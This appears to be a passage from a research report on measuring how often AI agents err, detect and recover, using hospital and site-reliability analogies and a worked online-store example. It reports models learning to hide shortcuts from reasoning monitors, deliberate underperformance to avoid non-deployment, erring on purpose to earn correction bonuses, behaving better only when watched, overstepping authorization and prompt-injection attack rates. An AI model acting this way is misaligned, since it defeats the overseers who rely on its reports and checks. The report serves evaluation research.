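Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, matching the 26% rise in signs. The number it mentioned would fall from 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention would rise from 11 to 46. A monitor that catches every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning would detect 64% of shortcuts at the end, down from 89%, and would miss about four times as many. Mentioned shortcuts would have fallen by only 10%, far less than the words did. The model may have written less about each shortcut, or considered and rejected fewer of them.

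In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less. It doesn't establish that the penalty also made the model take more shortcuts, since that can happen in ordinary training. Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

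Other developers have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward function. The same error affected two earlier models, and Anthropic didn't notice it for a long time. The exposure makes the models' reasoning weaker evidence of good behavior, though it doesn't by itself prove that the reasoning became less informative.

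Developers may also be tempted to train on the reasoning deliberately. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that a monitor reading a coding agent's reasoning caught shortcuts far better than one that saw only the agent's actions and outputs. Adding this monitor to the reward produced more capable and better-aligned agents, but the paper claims this only for light training.

A model's reasoning can become misleading even if nobody penalizes mentions of shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that some models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem. This happened when training included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original behavior. The penalty may have discouraged the models from writing about cheating because they rarely did so before this training.

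### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for honestly reporting its violations without rewarding the violations or penalizing the model for admitting them. After the model answers, a system message asks for a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

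OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke violations. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers. This figure depends on both how often the model broke instructions and how often it confessed. The model left 8.8% of violations unreported if half of its answers contained one, but 44% if only a tenth did.

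False confessions should be measured separately, as should false alarms about tool faults. The rate of false confessions can vary a lot between models. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked models about traits such as inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four traits it had not been trained to have, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. The rates for two Qwen models were between 0% and 2.5%.

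OpenAI also tested training with a judge that was easy to fool. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and a weak judge often accepted them. The judge became worse at spotting these failures during training. The confessions became more accurate even though the same weak judge scored them, and the model eventually confessed to nearly all of its failures.

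In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because honesty is usually the easier way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a coding model has a 10% chance of solving a problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them earns more reward on average. If a false report also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, an honest report earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That is likely, because the model can point to what it did wrong.

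The argument is weaker when the judge can't recognize a false denial. The judge can check an admission by looking at the error it identifies, but checking a denial means examining the whole answer, which may be as hard as judging the answer in the first place. If false denials succeeded 95% of the time and honest admissions 90%, training would favor denial. More capable models might be able to write denials that the judge can't recognize as false.

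Separating the rewards also doesn't protect the reports from every kind of pressure. If a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one that reports the fewest violations, it may be selecting for underreporting rather than good behavior.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a case in which a model's claims about its work affected its main score. A language model judged answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the answers increasingly included claims that they met the criteria, even when a requested derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge could still give them high scores. The researchers regraded the answers with instructions not to give credit for such claims alone.

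OpenAI describes its confession work as a small-scale proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it. Almost all the violations that confessions missed occurred when the model was confused or didn't recognize its mistake. This suggests that the model rarely hid violations deliberately, but it also limits how much confessions can help with recovery. For example, an agent that enables roaming on the wrong phone line may not detect the error and so wouldn't report it.

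In a later training run, Barak and colleagues compared reports from before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to say that it had failed an objective and less likely to say that it wasn't sure. When the model had behaved well, training changed the reports little.

Results on one test seemed to get worse after training. In this test, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer questions wrongly on purpose. After training, the model less often fully confessed to doing this. Most of the cases without a full confession were borderline, because the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to stay below the limit.

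Barak and colleagues also compared confessions with written reasoning as evidence for a monitor. The monitor often did worse with confessions than with reasoning, although adding confessions helped in some cases. Many of these tests were about whether a hint had influenced an answer. Confessions were not designed to report this, because it isn't a violation. The researchers also warn that a model might answer honestly about the rules it lists but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

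Training a model to confess could also change how it behaves, because the same weights produce the answer and the report. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training an adapter to report honestly. The adapter is an added set of weights that is switched off while the model writes its answer. Training it can't change the error rate, so a developer can improve detection and measure the improvement on the same answers.

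### Rewarding a better second answer

Reporting an error doesn't correct it. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) describes SCoRe, a method for training models to improve their own answers. The model answered a problem, received a message that there might be an error, and answered again. The message was the same whether or not the first answer was right.

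The researchers first tried rewarding only the model's second answer. Both answers improved, but the gap between them didn't grow, because the model learned to give its best answer first and then keep it unchanged. This earned as much reward on the training problems as learning to correct a mistake.

SCoRe tries to prevent this in two stages. In the first, it rewards the second answer while a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. This gives the model mistakes to practice on. In the second stage, it rewards both answers and adds a bonus:

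bonus = α × (second score − first score)

where a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and α sets the size of the bonus. Changing a right answer to a wrong one makes the bonus negative.

The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition math, as shares of all problems.

| | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong changed to right | Right changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
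| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Before training, the model's second attempt was 11.2 percentage points less accurate than its first. After training, it was 4.4 points more accurate, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from fixing more wrong answers. Among problems the model first got wrong, its recovery rate rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

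In programming, by contrast, Gemini 1.0 Pro's recovery rate rose from about 17% to 32%, and most of the gain came from fixing more wrong answers. Kumar and colleagues also found that both the first stage and the bonus helped. On the math problems, the second attempt added 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 points without the bonus.

A newer method shows that a recovery rate can be misleading when training also teaches a model to keep its right answers. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained models to argue against their own answers, judge whether the argument was right, and answer again. They tested each model on 327 questions by showing it objections, some right and some wrong, from other models and from itself.

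For Qwen3-8B, the published results imply the following rates:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 68% | 73% |
| Wrong first answers corrected | 45% | 28% |
| Right first answers abandoned | 28% | 6% |
| Final answer right | 63% | 76% |

When the model had been wrong and an objection was correct, it ended with the right answer 53% of the time after training, down from 84%. Despite this lower recovery rate, its final answers improved overall because it gave up fewer right ones. Rewarding only recovery could instead teach a model to accept every objection. In a safety setting, such a model would readily admit a real mistake but might also reverse a correct refusal when a user complained.

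### Errors made in order to be corrected

A bonus for correction can also make it profitable to err first. With a bonus weight of 10, adding SCoRe's rewards for the two answers gives:

| First answer | Second answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

When α is greater than 1, a model that can already solve a problem earns more by getting it wrong first, because a correction earns 1 + α and two right answers earn only 2. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1.

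SCoRe's results don't show the model learning to err first. On the math test, 60.0% of first answers were right whether or not training included the bonus. SCoRe also penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior, which may help prevent the problem.

When Abbasloo and Cheng reran SCoRe with a bonus weight of 10, first answers were still better than before training. But for Gemma-2 9B, accuracy averaged 32.9% across nine benchmarks, compared with about 37% for the other training methods. The bonus could have caused some of this gap, but SCoRe also kept first answers close to the original model's for half of the training, which could explain it too.

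Rewarding a model for improving its answer can make its first answers worse. *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to draw a box around part of an object in a picture and then adjust it. Each box was scored from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct area. Suppose the bonus is simply the improvement in score, and the final box scores 0.7. A first box that scores 0.6 then earns a bonus of 0.1, while one that misses completely earns 0.7. With this kind of bonus, the quality of the first boxes collapsed toward zero.

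The researchers prevented this by requiring the model to beat both another system's score and the score of its own first attempt. If the other system scores 0.5, a useless first box raises the bonus only from 0.1 to 0.2. The model also loses the separate reward for a good first box, so it no longer gains by erring first.

Abbasloo and Cheng also report seeing models give worse first answers so that they could correct them, but provide no figures. Their final reward scheme removes most of this incentive. A right first answer earns 1, and a right final answer earns another 1, or 2 if the first answer and the objection were both wrong. Correcting an error therefore earns at most 2, the same as giving two right answers, apart from a smaller reward for judging the objection correctly.

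*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model whose rewards for particular behaviors kept rising while its accuracy fell, and recommends giving those rewards only when the answer is correct. That stops a model from earning them for wrong answers. But a model could still earn a reward for correcting errors it made on purpose, because its final answer would be correct.

These observed cases involve wrong answers and badly placed boxes. It is still a prediction that a model might produce unsafe text to earn credit for withdrawing it, but developers have used similar rewards in safety training. *QA-LIGN* (2025) had a model draft an answer, reflect on it and revise it. The model received a bonus, also with a weight of 10, for improving on the draft. *QA-LIGN* also scored the draft, which creates some incentive to make it safe, but whether that is enough depends on the size of the two rewards.

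### Telling the effects apart

After training, a model's detection or recovery score could improve because it makes fewer errors, repairs them better, makes errors that are harder to see, or makes errors in order to correct them. The table shows what each of these changes would usually do on its own. An independent check examines the model's actions and their results without relying on its reasoning or reports. Supplied errors are created by the evaluator, as in the tests of Self-ReSET.

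| Change | Errors the model mentions | Errors found by an independent check | Recovery from supplied errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors | Fall | Fall | Little change |
| Better repair | Little change | Little change | Rises |
| Less visible errors | Fall | No fall | Little change |
| Errors made to be corrected | Rise | Rise | Little change |

Google's run fits the pattern for less visible errors, and checking the solutions provided the independent evidence. Without such a check, hidden errors can also make recovery look better. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, mentions them all and repairs 40, for a recovery rate of 40%. After training, it still repairs 40 but mentions only 20 of the 60 it leaves unrepaired. Only 60 errors are now recorded, so the recorded recovery rate rises to 67% because of the same kind of recording bias that affects hospitals.

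To check whether a correction bonus teaches a model to make errors it can then correct, an evaluator should score first outputs separately and compare them with those of a model trained the same way but without the bonus. Comparing them only with the model's outputs before this training could miss the problem. Abbasloo and Cheng found that first answers improved under every training method, so a bonus could make first answers worse than they would have been without it, even if they were still better than before training.

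When evaluators supply the errors, a model can't make the test easier by producing mistakes that are easy to correct. But the results can overstate how well the model corrects its own errors. Kumar and colleagues trained one model on wrong answers paired with right ones. During training, it got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers but worse at correcting its own. Evaluators therefore need to test recovery from both supplied errors and the model's own.

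Better behavior should also persist when the model has no reason to think anyone is watching. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro exploited a task depended on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. Evaluators can vary those beliefs by giving the model the same tasks with different descriptions of the monitoring. If independent checks find few errors only when the description says monitoring is strict, the training has probably taught the model to avoid errors only when it believes it is closely monitored. A score measured under strict monitoring will then overstate how safe the model is when monitoring is weaker.

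## Designing a recovery measure for AI systems

A hypothetical online store uses an agent to handle refunds, orders and changes to customers' accounts. The agent completes 5,000 tasks a month, and the store wants to know how often the agent makes errors and how often it recovers from them. The measure described here is this report's own design, based on the hospital and AI cases, and the store's numbers are invented.

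### Deciding what to count

Before anyone looks at how tasks ended, the store defines an error as an action that changes a customer's money, orders or data in a way the customer didn't ask for, or a false statement about such a change. If reviewers decided what counted as an error after seeing the outcome, they might dismiss a wrong order as trivial when the agent had already cancelled it, but count the same mistake when the parcel arrived. The recovery rate would then be too low. A team that wanted a better score could do the opposite and decide that the mistakes its agent failed to repair weren't errors.

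The definition also needs a list of error types, and reviewers should assign each error's type from the state of the records just after the error. If they waited, they might count an error that worsened through neglect as a hard case, like the overlooked pneumonia that became a case of shock in the Swiss hospital data.

Next, the store needs a way to find errors that doesn't depend on the agent's own monitor. Suppose the monitor flags 300 tasks in a month. Reviewers check all of these and a random half of the other 4,700, without knowing which ones the monitor flagged. They compare what each customer asked for with what changed in the records, and find errors in 90 flagged tasks and 5 unflagged ones. Doubling the 5 gives an estimate of 10 missed errors, so there were about 100 errors and the monitor detected about 90% of them. With so few cases, the true number missed could be anywhere from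 5 to 19, which puts the detection rate between 83% and 95%. Checking only a tenth of the unflagged tasks would be much less work, but would find only about one missed error.

A count of the monitor's flags can't replace this review. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding-agent tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when testers ask it to. Astra did better on other alignment tests too, so much of the drop may be real, but some of it could come from errors that the monitor now misses.

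Reviewers who look only at records will also miss some harm. A customer might lose money because the agent gave the wrong deadline for returning a coat, even though the account records are correct. The store therefore goes through complaints and disputed card payments and reviews those tasks in the same way. If this turns up five harmed customers for whom the reviewers can find no error, Silber's rule for hospitals would count all five as unrecovered errors. Reporting them on a separate line is safer, because some of these harms may have another cause, such as a courier losing the parcel. Five is also a minimum, since many people never complain.

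Finally, the store sets a time limit of 24 hours. An error counts as recovered if, within that time, the records are correct, the repair hasn't damaged anything else, and the agent hasn't misled the customer about it. Every error gets the full 24 hours, including those made on the last day of the month. The limit should depend on how soon the harm becomes permanent, so a day may be fine for a duplicate charge but far too long for a leaked password.

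The monthly results might look like this, assuming no task contains more than one error:

| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (E) | 100 of 5,000 tasks | 2.0% |
| Detection | 90 of 100 errors | 90% |
| False alarms | 210 of 4,900 tasks without an error | 4.3% |
| Correction | 84 of 100 errors | 84% |
| Recovery within 24 hours (R) | 78 of 100 errors | 78% |
| Unrecovered harm (U) | 22 of 5,000 tasks | 0.44% |
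| Harm with no recorded error | 5 of 5,000 tasks | 0.10% |

The store should publish all the rows together. Six errors were corrected but not recovered, because the repair came too late or did other damage. The monitor's false-alarm rate was only 4.3%, but 210 of its 300 flags were wrong. If the agent cancels every flagged order, the cancellations would affect more customers than the errors do.

### How prevention can lower the recovery rate

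Suppose 80 of the 100 errors are easy to repair, such as a wrong delivery date, and 20 are hard, such as a payment to the wrong person. If the agent recovers from 90% of the easy errors (72) and 30% of the hard ones (6), it recovers from 78 in total.

The developer then finds a way to prevent 60 of the easy errors. The agent still repairs each kind at the same rate as before, recovering from 18 of the 20 remaining easy errors and 6 of the 20 hard ones. The recovery rate falls to 24 ÷ 40 = 60%, but unrecovered harms also fall, from 22 to 16. A manager who judged the developer on the recovery rate alone would penalize an improvement in safety.

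Standardization removes this effect, as it did for the two bicycle shops. The store weights the recovery rate for each type of error by the original mix:

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

The recovery rate can also rise without any improvement. Suppose the monitor starts logging 100 trivial alerts a month that resolve themselves, such as a page that loads on the second try. If these count as errors, the agent has recovered from 178 of 200, or 89%, but the same 22 customers are harmed.

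| | Errors | Recovery rate | Standardized rate | Unrecovered harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original month | 100 | 78% | 78% | 22 |
| 60 easy errors prevented | 40 | 60% | 78% | 16 |
| 100 trivial alerts added | 200 | 89% | 82% | 22 |

In the last row, the standardized rate is still too high because the alerts were counted in the "easy" category and raised its recovery rate from 90% to 96%. Putting them in a separate category, with no weight in the original mix, would bring the standardized rate back to 78%. A written definition of an error would exclude them. The doubling of the error rate from 2% to 4% is also a warning sign.

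This kind of padding need not be deliberate. Depierre (2021) writes in *Seeing like an SRE* that, in his experience, when companies base decisions on how fast their engineers repair faults, the engineers are likely to adjust what they call an incident and when they say it began and ended.

Standardization has three weaknesses. The first is that, like any risk adjustment, it corrects only for recorded differences. Suppose half of the 80 easy errors are very easy (100% recovered) and half are moderately easy (80% recovered), but the store's list doesn't separate them. If the developer prevents all 40 very easy errors and 20 of the moderately easy ones, the recovery rate for "easy" errors falls from 90% to 80%. The standardized rate falls to 70%, although the agent is as skilled as before.

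The estimate also becomes less certain, because only 20 easy errors remain each month after the prevention work, and they carry 80% of the weight. The standardized rate of 78% could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. If the developer prevented every easy error, the store would have no recovery rate for easy errors to put into the formula.

The original mix also goes out of date. If the developer next raises the recovery rate for hard errors from 30% to 50%, the standardized rate rises by only 4 points, to 82%, under the original weights. Under the current mix, which is half hard errors, it rises by 10 points, from 60% to 70%, and unrecovered harms fall from 16 to 12. The original mix is useful for checking whether repair has got worse, but the current mix is better for deciding what to improve next.

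### Why randomizing tasks is not enough

A developer might compare an old and a new version of the agent by randomly assigning each task to one of them. This makes error rates and unrecovered harm rates fair to compare, because both cover every task, but not recovery rates, which cover only the tasks that went wrong. The version itself affects which tasks those are. If each version gets 5,000 tasks and the new one prevents 60 easy errors, the recovery rates would be 78% for the old version and 60% for the new one, as in the comparison over time.

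Medical researchers have the same problem. Rubin's *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* gives the example of a drug trial that measures quality of life, in which some patients die before the assessment. If the drug keeps very sick patients alive, survivors in the drug group may have a worse average quality of life than survivors in the other group, even if the drug made nobody feel worse. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) state the general rule that a comparison of patients grouped by something observed after treatment has no valid causal interpretation unless that thing is essentially random, given the treatment and the patients' known characteristics.

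Frangakis and Rubin proposed a solution in 2002, called principal stratification. Instead of grouping cases by what happened, it groups them by what would happen under each treatment. For the store's agent, every task belongs to one of four groups:

| | New version would err | New version would not err |
|---|---|---|
| Old version would err | Persistent error | Prevented error |
| Old version would not err | New error | No error |

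Tasks can be grouped by which versions of the system would err on them, so a task's group doesn't depend on which version handles it. Repair can be compared directly only on persistent errors, the tasks where both versions would err, because otherwise at least one version has nothing to repair. But each task goes to only one version, so when the old version errs, nobody can see whether the new one would have erred too.

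It helps to add the assumption that the new version never makes an error on a task the old one would get right. All 40 of the new version's errors are then persistent, and it recovered from 24 of them (60%). *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* makes the equivalent assumption in analyzing a trial of telecare (remote monitoring or support), which is that no one who died with telecare would have survived without it.

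About 40 of the old version's 100 errors must also be persistent, but nobody knows which ones. The old version failed to repair 22 errors. If all 22 were persistent, it recovered from 18 of the 40 persistent errors (45%). If none were, it recovered from all 40. So the update could have improved recovery from persistent errors by up to 15 percentage points or worsened it by up to 40.

Knowing the type of each error narrows the range. Both versions made 20 hard errors, so under the same assumption all the hard errors are persistent, and the old version recovered from 6 of them. The old version failed to recover from 8 of its 80 easy errors, so it recovered from 12 to 20 of the 20 persistent easy ones. In total, it recovered from 18 to 26 of the 40 persistent errors, so the effect of the update is between a gain of 15 percentage points and a loss of 5. Chance would widen this range.

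The assumption is reasonable for telecare but doubtful for a retrained model, which may well fail at some tasks its predecessor could do. Researchers also disagree about how useful the method is. One topic discussed at the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials* was whether an HIV vaccine lowers the amount of virus in people who would become infected with or without it. Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected that nobody knows who these people are. Devan Mehrotra replied that his team had used the method for the main analysis of a landmark trial, where they thought the vaccine was less likely to prevent infection. If a vaccine prevents few infections, nearly everyone who becomes infected belongs to the group of interest. Similarly, selection matters little when an update leaves almost all errors in place.

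At the other extreme, the group may be tiny. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* warns that it could even be empty, and that the method relies on assumptions no real experiment could test.

Unlike doctors, AI evaluators can run both versions on copies of the same task and see where both err. This method is imperfect, because an agent may err on one run and not the next, and the two versions may make different errors on the same task. Shared checkpoints solve the problem more completely, because neither version affects which errors enter the comparison.

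However, checkpoints leave out any new kinds of error that the update introduces, and some may contain errors that the new version never makes. They also don't show how often each version errs, so the store has to combine their recovery rates with error rates from ordinary use. It should do this separately for each type of error:

U = sum over all types of (error rate for the type × share not recovered)

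After the prevention work, easy and hard errors each occur in 0.4% of tasks, so the predicted rate of harm is 0.4% × 0.1 + 0.4% × 0.7 = 0.32%. The store can compare this with the harm it finds. If the true figure is much higher, the checkpoints are probably easier than the agent's real errors, or the agent is making errors not on the list.

### How many errors a comparison needs

Suppose one version recovers from 60% of its errors and another from 70%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power), with a 5% chance of a false positive if there is no difference. The number of errors needed for each version is

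n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ 0.1²

where 0.65 is the average of the two rates and 0.1 is the difference between them. This gives about 356 errors per version. At an error rate of 2%, each version has to complete 17,800 tasks to produce that many. The store would need about seven months to test both versions on its normal work, and by then it would probably have replaced them.

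The test needs more tasks as prevention improves, reaching 44,500 per version at an error rate of 0.8%. Comparing rates of unrecovered harm instead wouldn't help. With a 2% error rate, the two versions would have unrecovered harm rates of 0.8% and 0.6%, and telling these apart would take about 27,300 tasks per version. This matches what Silber's group argued about hospital death rates. However, comparing recovery rates is valid only if the two versions make similar errors.

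Checkpoints avoid most of the waiting because evaluators can reuse the same errors for every version. Evaluators can also compare two versions error by error, and only the errors from which one version recovers and the other doesn't affect the result. If only the new version recovers on 15% of checkpoints and only the old version on 5%, about 155 checkpoints are enough to detect the ten-point difference. If the two versions' results are independent, the number goes back up to about 360. The 129 checkpoints in *SecondChance* are therefore a reasonable number for detecting large differences but too few for detecting one of ten points. If one model recovered from 60% of them, a second model with independent results would have to recover from about 76% for evaluators to detect the difference reliably.

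Each type of error requires the same sample size. A store that wants to know whether recovery from hard errors rose from 60% to 70% needs about 356 hard errors per version. Hard errors are a fifth of its original mix, so it would have to run 89,000 tasks with each version or collect hard errors specially for the test.

### Why average repair time misleads

Companies that run online services often judge recovery by mean time to repair, or to recovery (MTTR). According to Nash's *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, the measure comes from factory production lines, where the same parts break in the same ways and take a predictable time to fix.

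In a 2021 report for Google, Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, tested whether it works for online services. He simulated an improvement that always shortened incidents, using data from three companies. Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, gives the number of incidents behind each company's data, and Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes the results:

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
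|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents on record | 798 | 350 | 2,186 |
| Of these, in 2019 | 173 | 103 | 609 |
| Simulations in which average repair time got worse | 38% | 40% | 20% |
| Simulations showing an improvement of at least 15 minutes | 49% | 50% | 64% |

Even at the company with the most incidents, the average moved in the wrong direction one time in five. Nash repeated the exercise with other companies' data, shortening every incident by 10%, and got similar results. The measure was nearly reliable only for a company with thousands of incidents, where it was still sometimes wrong.

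A few very long incidents dominate the average repair time. Suppose that nine of the store's ten repairs take one hour each and the tenth takes 91 hours, for an average of 10 hours. The next month, every repair is 10% faster, but by chance two of the ten are of the long kind, and the average rises to about 17 hours. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) suggests checking whether a small number of long incidents account for most of a company's total downtime. If they do, the average of past repair times is a poor guide to the true average.

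Average repair time also leaves out errors that nobody repairs. Suppose the store's easy repairs take one hour and its hard ones take ten. In the original month, 72 easy and 6 hard repairs average 1.7 hours. If the agent learns to repair the other 14 hard errors, the average rises to 3.0 hours, although unrecovered harms fall from 22 to 8. Preventing 60 easy errors also raises the average, to 3.3 hours.

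Customers can also experience much longer delays than the average suggests. Brooker (2026) explains this with the inspection paradox: a long outage affects more people than a short one, because more people arrive while it lasts. The average wait for someone who arrives at a random moment during an outage is

(average of the squared repair times) ÷ (2 × average repair time)

For the nine one-hour repairs and the 91-hour one, the formula gives 829 ÷ 20, or about 41 hours, compared with an average repair time of 10 hours. The formula fits errors that many people run into, such as a broken login page. A duplicate charge affects one customer however long it lasts, so the ordinary average describes the wait correctly, though that average is still unstable.

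A recovery rate with a fixed time limit avoids most of these problems. In the example, nine of ten repairs are finished within two hours, whether the last takes 30 hours or 300. Errors that are never repaired count as failures instead of being left out. The store could report the share recovered within an hour, a day and a month, and describe each of the longest cases. It would still need a clear rule for when an error begins. Nash notes that the start and end of an incident are often a matter of judgment, and that in some records the end comes before the start.

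Nash also recommends studying near misses. In one of her examples, from 2019, engineers noticed that a test certificate had expired. The system was still running only because its existing connections had never been interrupted, and any interruption would have made it reject new ones. The team eventually restarted all its services, despite the risk, and avoided an outage. An average of outage times would leave out this episode, but the store's measure would count it as an error followed by recovery.

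### Scores before and after safeguards

Many AI systems combine a model with separate safeguards, such as software that blocks dangerous requests. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) for the research organization FAR.AI, called on companies to publish test results from both before and after safety measures are applied. The earlier test shows how much harm a model could do if the measures failed, and the later test shows whether they work. Most companies published only one of the two. OpenAI had reported both for its model o1, but Anthropic had reported only the earlier test for Claude 3.5, and Google only the later one for Gemini 1.5.

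They illustrated the argument with four models. They had no access to versions without safety measures, so they used harmless-looking chemistry questions to estimate the models' dangerous knowledge. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of these correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and o1 with fewer than 15%. The chemistry score isn't an error rate, because it measures what a model can do and not how often it does harm.

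The same idea can apply to errors, though. If a model does harm in 10% of trials without a safeguard and 2% with it, the safeguard stopped about 80% of the harm. Published harm rates with and without a safeguard therefore give a rough estimate of its recovery rate.

By 2026, some companies were publishing such pairs, but only for some tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes them for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In the hardest coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The safeguards were probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against models that reason before acting, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

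| Model | Without probes | With probes | Share of successful attacks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 61% |

Sonnet 5 is by far the safest model without probes, but Fable 5.1 is slightly safer with them. The last column again compares selected cases, so it can't show whether probes work badly with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 resists most attacks by itself, and the ones that succeed may be subtle enough to get past the probes too. Testers could check this by running the probes on one fixed set of attacks.

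The figures for Fable 5.1 also describe more than one model. When another safeguard detects a possible cybersecurity risk, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests in the test without probes, including every request where an attack succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself. The 56.9% fairly describes the service without probes but not the new model, so evaluators should publish results for each model and for the whole service.

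Comparing scores with and without safeguards can also mix prevention with recovery. On requests related to eating disorders, Fable 5.1 gave unsafe answers 4.3% of the time without a system prompt and 0.6% on Anthropic's website, where standing instructions tell it how to handle such topics. Those instructions prevent some unsafe answers, and the probes also act before the model has done anything wrong. A second safeguard, auto mode, can block a dangerous action that the model has already chosen. In a browser test, attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode, which combines this blocking with the probes. The test doesn't separate the effects of the two, but a developer could do so by switching on one safeguard at a time.

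The same document reports other results only for the model without the extra safeguards that users would encounter, including Fable 5.1's refusal rates for malicious coding (90.3%) and malicious computer use (85.7%). OpenAI likewise tests resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) without its production safeguards, and states that this measures only one layer of protection. However, it tested some conversations about self-harm and violence both with and without a system that combines warning signs across conversations.

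Scores measured without safeguards are worth publishing because safeguards can fail and access can vary. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model sold with strong safeguards to the public and lighter ones to approved organizations. Results for both versions on the same tests would be useful to each group. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that scores without safeguards describe a product nobody can use, citing Claude Fable 5, whose score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when its safeguards interfered. The objection is right about what users should expect, and the size of the drop is a reason to publish false alarms too.

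Pairs of scores are uninformative when the model makes no errors in the test. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond what they were authorized to do. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Safeguards could not lower Astra's rate below zero, so the test can't measure how well they would work if Astra did overstep. To measure that, evaluators would have to supply the violation themselves, as checkpoint tests do.
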